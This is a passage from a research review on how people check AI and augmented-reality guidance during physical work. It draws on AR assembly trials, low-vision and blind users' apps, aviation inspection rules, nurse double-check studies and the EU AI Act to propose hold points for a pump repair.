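Zhang, Albers and colleagues (2024), in *Should I Evaluate My Augmented Reality System in an Industrial Environment?*, tested whether the setting changes the results. Thirty-two manufacturing apprentices did simple and more complex AR-guided assembly tasks in a classroom and in an industrial workshop. They were faster, made fewer errors and reported more flow, the feeling of being absorbed, in the workshop. They had expected to do better in the classroom.

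So a classroom test may underestimate how well people work with guidance on the shop floor. But the comparison was between the two settings, so it doesn't show whether AR's advantage over paper or a tablet is larger or smaller in a workshop. The apprentices might have done better there with any instructions. Flow also has a drawback, since a technician absorbed in the flange bolts could be less likely to notice a leak.

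Experienced workers may gain little from AR on a familiar kind of job. *Comparing Human Factors for Augmented Reality Supported Single-User and Collaborative Repair Operations* includes a study of 50 technical apprentices in Germany who regularly did similar repairs but had never used AR. They were faster with paper than with any AR version, and made very few errors with either. They rated both headset versions less usable than graphics projected onto the work. They found the task fairly easy and said the AR systems felt less efficient.

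The apprentices in Gürerk and colleagues' windshield experiment did a real repair, but in unusually good conditions. They worked in a training centre they already knew, with other people kept out, and an expert limited the noise and kept them focused on the repair. These conditions made the comparison between glasses and phones fairer, but also removed the interruptions that make people lose their place or skip a check.

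### Novices in a physical laboratory

In February 2026, Hong et al. (not the team that studied speech and pictures) published a randomised trial of language-model help for 153 novices in a physical laboratory. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of participants with the help and 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. By Newcombe's method, the result is compatible with the help either lowering the completion rate or raising it by about seven percentage points, which would roughly double it. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in the share of novices who complete the whole sequence, but not a modest one. It used models from mid-2025, so newer models might do better.

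Randomisation is the main strength of a trial like this. If people choose whether to use an assistant, those who do may differ from those who don't in skill or enthusiasm, which could explain a difference in results. But the trial did not test display format, so it can't show whether the novices would have done better with a headset. A completion rate also combines many causes of failure, so it doesn't separate people who followed a bad instruction from people who followed a good one clumsily.

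### Scientists who keep AI away from the bench

Experienced scientists have reasons to avoid AI entirely for some physical work. Hou, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 scientific practitioners, including neuroscientists, nuclear fusion researchers and a biochemist, for *Beyond the Desk*. Most of the interviews took place at the interviewees' workplaces. The interviewees used AI mainly at their desks, for tasks such as programming and planning.

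The reason they gave most often was the consequences of a mistake. One neuroscientist spends about six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the device he implants in their brains. The surgery takes at least eight hours. He weighs the time AI would save against the time he would lose if it were wrong. If losing a rat wastes the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work, an answer that saves him one hour is worth using only if it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing him to lose the rat.

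The neuroscientist could check the answer first, but checking would use up some of the hour. He can also avoid the risk of a wrong instruction by not asking. The technician's choice is different because she already has the assistant and only decides whether to check it.

Some of the scientists couldn't have used an assistant anyway. A fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks from its clean room to prevent contamination. The neuroscientist can't bring a phone into his experiment room because its signals might interfere with his recordings. Other scientists had trouble describing the problem in words, such as how a robot was moving when it went wrong. Low use of AI in laboratories therefore doesn't depend only on its accuracy.

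Some users were more willing to use AI guidance when a mistake would do little harm. A primate researcher in the Republic of Congo, building equipment partly out of driftwood, asked ChatGPT's voice assistant which tool and blade would cut acrylic. A bad answer might ruin a sheet of acrylic, and he would see the crack.

When Hou and colleagues asked the scientists to design an ideal assistant, many wanted help with memory and attention. The biochemist said a colleague had left an incubator door open, which ended an experiment and delayed the work for weeks. She imagined a system that would detect the open door and alert someone in another room. A neuroscientist wanted to ask the assistant before starting whether he had forgotten anything, because people in his laboratory often forget to switch on the equipment that records the data.

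These requests are sensible, but some don't need AI. A cheap switch on the incubator door could trigger the same alert, probably more reliably than a camera that has to recognize an open door. Software that interprets images is more useful where no simple sensor exists.

Eight of the 12 preferred help that stays in the background until someone asks for it. A materials scientist wanted a flashing light rather than a system that announced her mistakes aloud, which she said "would drive me nuts." Six, including two of those eight, wanted a mixture, with the system interrupting when they were about to make a mistake. One wanted to set the threshold for interruptions himself. None had months of experience with such a system, so they may have underestimated how annoying false alarms would be, or how easily they would come to depend on the alerts.

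Interviews like these can show why people avoid a tool and which mistakes worry them, but not how often the tool would be wrong or whether the imagined monitor would prevent mistakes. Hou and colleagues didn't watch the scientists do the high-stakes work, and they note that their volunteers were probably more open to AI than average. Before the scientists sketched their designs, the researchers showed them what current AI could do with images, which may have influenced what they asked for.

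### Overlays that people can compare with the world

A diary study of people with low vision better shows what happens when overlays are often wrong in daily life. In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a phone app that marks objects such as kerbs, cars and crossings on the live camera picture. The participants used it outdoors alongside their usual aids for about a week, for a total of 95 person-days.

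All 12 found errors by comparing the overlay with what they could see for themselves. They could do this during ordinary use because the overlay and the object were in the same picture. One also relied on common sense, and became suspicious when the marked pavement appeared as scattered pieces instead of a continuous path.

This suggests that overlays can make some errors of location easy to catch. A ring in the gap between two valves is obviously wrong. But if the system confuses two identical pumps, the ring looks just as correct on the wrong pump, and the technician has to read the tag to tell which pump it is. People using the app could judge a kerb outline without any other source because they knew what a kerb looks like.

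When the assistant makes a content error, the user may have nothing in view to compare the guidance against. If it omits the draining step, the procedure is dangerous even if every ring is in the right place. The app in the diary study marked objects but gave no procedure, so the study can't show how much easier location errors are to catch than content errors. A fair test would include both kinds of error in the same overlay.

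Some overlays also hid the signs that they were wrong. Two people reported that the app sometimes marked a step as part of the pavement, which concealed the change in height. Solid colour is especially likely to do this, and four people switched from solid overlays to outlines because the colour covered the objects. But three people noticed hazards that the app couldn't recognize, such as cracks, because the hazards showed up as uncoloured gaps in the pavement overlay.

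Missed objects are harder to catch than misplaced markings, because the person has to notice that something is absent. Wu and colleagues tested the recognition software on street photographs:

| Object | Share of real objects missed | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 17% | 16% |
| Pedestrian | 25% | 24% |
| Bench | 68% | 46% |
| Sewer drain | 70% | 40% |
| Crossing | 79% | 28% |

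Yet every participant's median rating of the app's accuracy was at least 3 out of 5. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the photographs may have included many distant objects that people don't need to see while walking. But someone who doesn't see a drain and gets no marking for it has no reason to lower the rating, so users' ratings can overstate accuracy by leaving out the errors that matter most.

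One woman relied on the app to tell the kerb from the pavement when both were wet and looked alike. Three people, including her, found that the app also got worse at recognizing paths in the rain. Comparing an overlay with one's own sight is only a partly independent check if the same conditions impair both. The technician has this problem in a dim pump room, where neither she nor the camera can easily read a tag, so a raised number that she could feel would help more than a second look.

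Two people also thought the app would be more accurate if they selected fewer objects, and changed their settings accordingly. Nobody told them whether this was true. One of them and another person set the background to fully dark, didn't realize this had turned the screen black, and thought the app was broken. One of these two left it that way for three days. A short laboratory session with a researcher present would probably have missed this.

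Eight people said the app divided their attention between the phone and their surroundings. One man thought it was unsafe to use while walking, so he stopped to scan and then put the phone away. He opened the app 28 times in one 36-minute session. Five people's distraction ratings fell over the week, which may mean they learned to manage the app or stopped minding the distraction.

No one reported a fall or an injury in 95 person-days of use, but that is still compatible with a true rate of about one fall per month of use. The overlays appeared on a phone, and several participants thought glasses would let them keep looking ahead, though the study didn't test this.

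### When checking takes more effort

Blind users can't make the same visual comparison, so they have to decide when an answer is worth checking. In *Say It My Way* (2026), Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues studied 11 blind people who used Be My AI, a commercial app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. The participants used it at home and elsewhere for 10 days and shared 363 conversations.

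How they checked depended on the stakes. Several trusted the app to identify food, clothes or cars. For medication, some asked a sighted person. They were cautious about using it to find their way, and often checked a location independently of the photograph, by walking over and touching the object or using a cane.

This fits the cost-benefit rule for checking, since the possible harm from a wrong medicine far outweighs the trouble of asking someone. The low-vision users could compare almost everything because each comparison took only a glance. The technician can likewise check a tag in front of her at a glance, but she is closer to the blind users' position when she needs to know the pressure inside a closed pipe.

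Stakes are only part of the explanation, since people may also go ahead with an answer because they can't easily check it. A few people accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which had complicated layouts that made the answers hard to verify. Others caught errors from background knowledge. When the app gave an implausibly early expiry date for a bag of salad, one woman "knew it couldn't be that old". She would have been less likely to catch a date that was wrong by a week.

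Some of their checks were weaker than they seemed. One person asked about colours several times and became more confident if the answers matched, but a system can repeat its mistake. The app told another person that a dog bed cost $699.90, and he asked whether the label said $69.99. The app then gave the right price, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had read the label again or just repeated his suggestion. A technician who asks, "Don't you mean valve 21?" may also get an answer that just repeats the suggestion.

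The findings on trust come largely from interviews with 11 people, so they show that stakes matter to some users, but not how often people in general check the AI's guidance. About 85% of the conversations happened when the person was not in a hurry, and 88% in a familiar place. People under pressure might check less.

### What commercial use can show

Be My AI is already part of daily life for some users, and some people with low vision use camera glasses such as Ray-Ban Meta for visual assistance. The scientists who troubleshoot equipment with ChatGPT are also getting guidance from a commercial product, though it wasn't designed for their laboratories. Much current use therefore involves a general assistant answering a question, rather than a system that follows the whole job and draws each step on the work.

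People also use products in ways that the terms exclude. Under its terms, Be My AI is not designed or intended as a mobility aid, but nearly 10% of the diary conversations included questions about where an object was or which way it faced. Many of these questions were harmless, such as where to find something on a shelf. The disclaimer gives no error rate for the app's answers to such questions.

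The diary study is independent of the app's maker, but it doesn't provide an error rate either. About 79% of the conversations were short exchanges that users considered successful. A conversation could count as a success even if the user believed a wrong reading of a microwave panel. To measure errors, a researcher would have to compare the answers with the objects.

There are few public, independently measured error rates for commercial guidance during hands-on work, and few incident reports. The failed Meta demonstration shows that a commercial assistant can misjudge progress, but one incident can't show how often this happens. Accident records may not help much either. If a technician opens a pressurised joint because an assistant told her to, the plant may record only that she failed to isolate the pipe.

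A vendor's report can show that a customer uses a system and for which jobs. If it gives task times from before and after the system was introduced, it can also show whether work became faster, but the system may not be the cause, because the plant may have rewritten its procedures or trained its staff in the same period. A claim of fewer errors is hard to interpret unless the report explains how the plant counted them and whether anyone inspected the finished work. These reports lack the figures needed to judge oversight, namely how many instructions were wrong and how many of those the workers followed. Usage logs alone can't supply them, because a log may record a step as complete whether or not the technician did it correctly.

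## Checking procedures for work guided by AI

In fields where a hidden mistake can kill people, someone often has to inspect the work itself, not just a log entry, before it goes back into use. Aviation has strict rules for this, but they failed in a well-documented accident.

### A second inspector in aircraft maintenance

eCFR's *§ 121.371 Required inspection personnel*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, forbids anyone to carry out a required inspection of their own work. The inspector must also have the training and authority for that particular inspection. Guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, the CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, explains what to look at. After work on the flight controls, the inspector examines every part that the mechanic disturbed, checks that the controls move freely over their full range, and watches that they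 move in the right direction.

On 8 January 2003, Air Midwest flight 5481 crashed just after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) traces the crash partly to maintenance two nights earlier. A mechanic had adjusted the cables of the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, and left it with about half its proper downward travel. The aircraft's load was also too far back, and the reduced travel alone would not have caused the crash.

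The mechanic had skipped nine steps that applied to the job. One of them, calibrating a flight recorder sensor, would have required him to set the elevator to an angle it could no longer reach, so it would probably have exposed the mistake. The inspector knew the mechanic was skipping steps, and thought the manufacturer never meant people to follow the whole procedure. The mechanic moved the controls through their travel from the cockpit, but nobody stood at the tail to see how far the elevator went.

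The inspection technically complied with the rule, because the inspector had not done the work. But he had trained the mechanic in the task he then inspected, and the NTSB thought this compromised his independence. A supervisor who learned the pump job from the same AI assistant as the technician would be in a similar position.

The NTSB wanted to ban people from inspecting work they had trained someone else to do, and to require a full functional check after work on any critical flight system. For the elevator, one person would move the control wheel while another measured the result at the tail. The manufacturer added such a check within weeks. Aerossurance's *Incorrectly Rigged B1900D N233YV, Air Midwest Flight 5481, Charlotte, NC* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, took 12 years to answer one of the recommendations on functional checks, and that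 the NTSB found the answer unacceptable because it covered only future aircraft certifications.

One accident can show how an inspection fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often inspections succeed. It still supports testing the finished system as well as reviewing the steps, because a functional check can expose a fault even when the mechanic and inspector misunderstand the procedure in the same way.

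### Computer-based procedures in nuclear plants

Operators in nuclear control rooms follow written procedures, especially in emergencies. With paper procedures, they have to keep their place by hand, and the page can't show the actual state of the plant. Computer-based procedures can keep the operator's place and show the plant's state, which makes them a precursor to AI assistants.

*Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2000) provides guidance, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for reviewing such systems. It covers how plants design the systems and put them into use. The guidance is based on earlier studies and leaves some aspects to future research because there was too little evidence.

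In an NRC simulator study, up to 11 crews from each of two plants worked through two simulated emergencies, a coolant leak and a loss of the means to remove heat, which gave 38 cases to analyse. In a number of these cases, the crews had to assess the situation and plan a response themselves because the procedures didn't fully cover what was happening. The study documents why operators still need to understand the plant even with good procedures, but it did not test whether computer-based procedures reduce errors.

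The nuclear crews used their judgment to supply something that the procedure lacked, whereas the mechanic in the Air Midwest case left out a step that would have revealed a fault, a decision that contributed to 21 deaths. A rule for the pump job should therefore let the technician stop or add a check freely, but require approval to leave one out.

### Time-outs and double checks in hospitals

In a surgical time-out, the team pauses before the first incision to confirm the patient, the operation and the body part. This is meant to prevent operations on the wrong person or the wrong side. How well it works depends partly on what the team has to confirm.

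An experiment with ten chemotherapy nurses compared two checklists for checking infusion pumps. The old one had only a general instruction at the top to compare the drug label with the patient's armband. The new one made this a specific item, and nurses caught 16 of 20 identity errors with it, compared with 3 of 20 with the old one. The new checklist also included an instruction to stop and ask whether the order made sense, but nurses using it caught none of the 30 errors of clinical judgment. A specific instruction such as "Read the tag on this pump" is therefore likely to work better than a general one such as "make sure everything is correct."

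Hospitals also ask two nurses to check some medicines before giving them. In an independent double check, each nurse verifies the drug, dose and other details without hearing what the other found. If one tells the other what to expect, the check is "primed", and both can make the same mistake.

Observers in a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which the rules required an independent double check. Only 36, or 1%, got one. Another 92.5% got a primed check, in which the nurses did not keep their checks separate, although the written policy explained in detail how to do so. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, counting departures from hospital policy as errors. These figures provide little evidence about independent checks, because there were so few.

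In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers are better than one. Only one of the three good-quality studies linked double checks to fewer errors. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) found that double checks helped in a simulation but still let many errors through. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked found the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks.

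A larger trial, published in March 2026, tested independent double-checking. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared simulated medicines with hidden errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. Pairs caught 77.7% of the errors and single nurses caught 66.3%, but only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from working in pairs. Less experienced nurses were noticeably worse at spotting errors as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, perhaps because they expected their partner to catch whatever they missed.

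### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose each of two checks misses a share $m$ of errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If each of two checks misses 20% of errors and the misses are unrelated, their correlation $\rho$ is 0 and only 4% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% get through. If both checks rely on the same faulty instruction, they miss the same errors, so $\rho$ is 1 and 20% get through. The second check then takes time and makes people feel safer without catching any more errors.

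Even when checkers work separately, their misses are partly related, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. If half the errors have a 5% chance of getting past each checker and the other half have a 35% chance, each checker misses 20% on average. About 6% of errors then get past both checkers, compared with 4% if their misses were unrelated.

The nurse trial makes it possible to compare this ideal with practice:

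| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by an independent pair | Expected from a pair if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| At least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Overall, adding a second nurse produced about half the gain that the simple calculation predicts. Experienced nurses came close to the predicted gain. The less experienced pairs caught fewer errors than single nurses did, though that difference could be due to chance. Under the formula, two checks can do worse than one only if each person checks less carefully when someone else is involved.

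An AI that checks its own guidance is likely to miss many of its own errors. Suppose 100 instructions are wrong, 60 because of a bad plan and 40 because the AI misread the camera image. If the AI checks a fresh image, it might catch 32 of the 40 camera errors. It would catch none of the 60 planning errors, because it would judge the new image against the same plan, so 68 errors would get through.

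If a technician then checks the instructions against the plant's own isolation plan and gauges, and catches 80% of the remaining errors, about 14 wrong instructions get past her. If she checks them against a plan that the AI wrote instead, she can catch only the camera errors, and about 62 get through. With these invented figures, what she checks against matters more than the number of checks.

The assistant can also prime the technician by telling her what to expect, as in "The gauge reads zero, please confirm." If it instead asks "What does the gauge read?", she has to look, unless the headset already shows its own reading beside the dial.

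### Two people and one automated aid

The nurses in these studies were checking a person's work. Skitka used the simulated flight task described earlier to test whether a second person helps when the possible error comes from a machine. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, again with six unannounced events and six wrong directives.

The pairs did not do detectably better than people working alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong directives. Telling them that they must verify every directive made no detectable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Participants whose training explained how automation leads people into these two kinds of error followed fewer wrong directives (2.59, compared with 3.84 after the normal training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

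A second person may still help, despite this result. The co-pilots had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve while they watched the displays, and only the pilots could press the buttons. With 48 crews of each kind, the study could also easily have missed a reduction of half an error out of six. A related NASA study of professional pilots found the same kinds of error in two-person crews, but had no pilots working alone for comparison.

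Responsibility might matter more than the number of people checking. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios that gave them chances to make automation errors. Holding some pilots more accountable than others had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

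For the pump job, these studies are evidence against asking a colleague to stand nearby and watch the work in general. A second person is more likely to help if she has one specific thing to check, her own source of evidence, and no other task at that moment.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. This person should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

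These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a change to the law postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain systems in employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws.

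Many guidance systems will probably fall outside Article 14. A cooking assistant isn't high-risk, and an ordinary repair assistant doesn't become high-risk merely because the repair could hurt someone. A surgical overlay is more likely to qualify, if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. The pump assistant is a borderline case. The Act covers AI used as a safety component in running a water supply, and its preamble lists water pressure monitoring as an example. An assistant that decides whether a waterworks pipe is safe to open could therefore qualify, while one that only displays the manual probably would not. If the same headset also rates the technician's performance for her employer, the Act's rules on employment could apply.

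Even where Article 14 does apply, awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that this bias can erode a user's meaningful control of an AI system. People whom Skitka's training had made aware of the bias still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives. Article 14 sets no hold points for physical work and doesn't say where instructions should appear. It does require two people to separately confirm most matches from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, before anyone acts on them.

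### A procedure for the pump

A plant could start by sorting the steps by whether the technician can undo them and how much harm a mistake could do. Holds belong before steps that she can't undo or that hide the evidence. The table below applies this to the pump. "Tested" means an experiment compared a similar choice with an alternative, though on a different job. "Borrowed" means another field has such a rule, and "reasoned" means the choice is supported only by argument. The procedure as a whole is an untested illustration, and a real plant's isolation rules would take priority over it.

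| Step | If it goes wrong | Evidence she needs | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the pump | Easy to correct now, dangerous later | Hold: she reads the tag and compares it with the work order (tested) | Tag number as text, with no ring (reasoned) |
| Lock off the power | The pump could start while she works on it | Hold: she presses start and the pump stays still (borrowed) | Switch number as text (reasoned) |
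| Close both valves | She can close them again | No hold, because the pressure check will test them (reasoned) | Valve numbers as text (reasoned) |
| Drain the pipe | She can drain it again | No hold: water runs out and the gauge falls (reasoned) | Short text in a panel (reasoned) |
| Undo the flange bolts | Can't be undone, and could injure her | Hold: the gauge between the valves reads zero and the open drain is dry; a second person checks both separately (borrowed) | Isolation plan on a separate screen, graphics off (reasoned) |
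| Fit the gasket and pump | The closed joint hides a twisted gasket | Hold: she looks at the gasket in place before closing the joint (borrowed) | Picture beside the joint, nothing drawn over it (tested) |
| Tighten the bolts | She can retighten them before refilling | No hold: the torque wrench gives a reading for each bolt (tested) | Overlay that shows which bolt comes next (tested) |
| Return to service | The joint could leak or burst | Hold: she refills the pipe slowly while a second person watches the joint from a safe distance (borrowed) | Text to one side, nothing drawn over the joint (tested) |

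The display changes with the technician's task. It gives her text when she has to find the right object, and it puts no graphics over anything she has to inspect. An overlay is most useful for showing the tightening order, when she already knows she is at the right flange and only needs to know which of several identical bolts comes next.

The pressure check uses both the gauge and the drain because a gauge can stick at zero and a blocked drain looks like an empty pipe. The worker should also read the gauge before closing the valves, when it should show the normal working pressure. If it already reads zero, a zero reading after the valves are closed doesn't show that the pressure has been released.

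The technician may stop, refuse an instruction or add a check at any time without asking anyone. Skipping a hold should require approval from a named engineer who knows the isolation plan. The assistant can pass on the request but must not grant it. The engineer has to be reachable on every shift. Air Midwest's manual required FAA approval for departures from a procedure, but the maintenance station had no support for obtaining it at night. The restriction on skipping steps comes from aviation, and the freedom to add checks is inferred from the nuclear simulator study.

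Checking is harder when a technician works alone. The CAA lets one person do the work and then reinspect it, but only in unforeseen circumstances, which don't include a shift that never had a second qualified person. The plant could let a colleague read the gauge through the headset's camera, with the assistant's graphics removed. This suggestion also rests on reasoning, and it wouldn't help if the camera were pointing at the wrong gauge.

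The record should give the instruction as it appeared, the gauge's tag and actual reading, and the names of both people. The practice of recording both names comes from the CAA's rules. A tick beside "pressure checked" is too vague. According to *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, one English hospital trust intended the second signature on an infusion to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses there thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe.

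If the technician skips a hold, the record should include the reason and who approved it. It should also include every instruction she refused and whether she was right to refuse it. The plant would then have a better estimate of how often the assistant is wrong, which she needs to judge when a check is worth the effort. The time this takes should not count against her when the plant measures her speed.

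### Will the checks become routine?

Extra checks take time that a busy plant may not have. In the Sydney hospital, each double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital. People also find ways around checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, the lack of a second nurse and a low perceived risk among the reasons nurses don't follow the rules, and warns that a completed form doesn't prove that anyone thought about the check.

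The pump procedure limits the extra time by using a second person at only two of its eight steps. If each check took five minutes, about the extra time that a set of medicines took in the 2026 trial, the two checks would add 10 minutes to the job, compared with 40 for checking every step. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' reply to the 2019 review, also defends double checks if hospitals use them selectively.

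Some evidence supports leaving part of the decision to the worker. When the Sydney rules made a double check optional, there were 29 errors per 100 doses that were double-checked and 37 per 100 that weren't. Nurses were more likely to choose a double check when they weren't doing two things at once. The analysis adjusted for this and other differences, but calmer conditions could still explain part of the lower error rate.

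By contrast, in *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian newborn units, those that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. This is a reason for caution, but it may not mean that selective checks cause errors. If fewer checks led to more errors, units with no double check should also have had higher odds than units that checked everything, but they did not clearly do so. Units may have introduced selective checks in response to frequent errors, or units with selective checks may be more willing to report their mistakes.

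Practice with planted errors could help technicians keep doing the remaining checks carefully. On a training rig filled with harmless water, the assistant might announce that the pipe is empty while the gauge still shows pressure. The trainer could see whether the technician read the gauge and explain afterwards what she missed. The evidence for this is indirect. Skitka's training explained automation errors but didn't let people practise on them, and it reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

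In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, staff typically identified or avoided six of the eight hazards but carried out only one of the seven items in the double check. A trainer who counted only the hazards would have missed how little of the check they did. So the plant should record whether the technician looked at the gauge, as well as whether she made the right decision.

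The plant would also need many trials before trusting a good result. If a technician catches all 30 errors planted over several training sessions, her true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Pooling the whole team's results would give a more precise average but could hide one person who never looks at the gauge.
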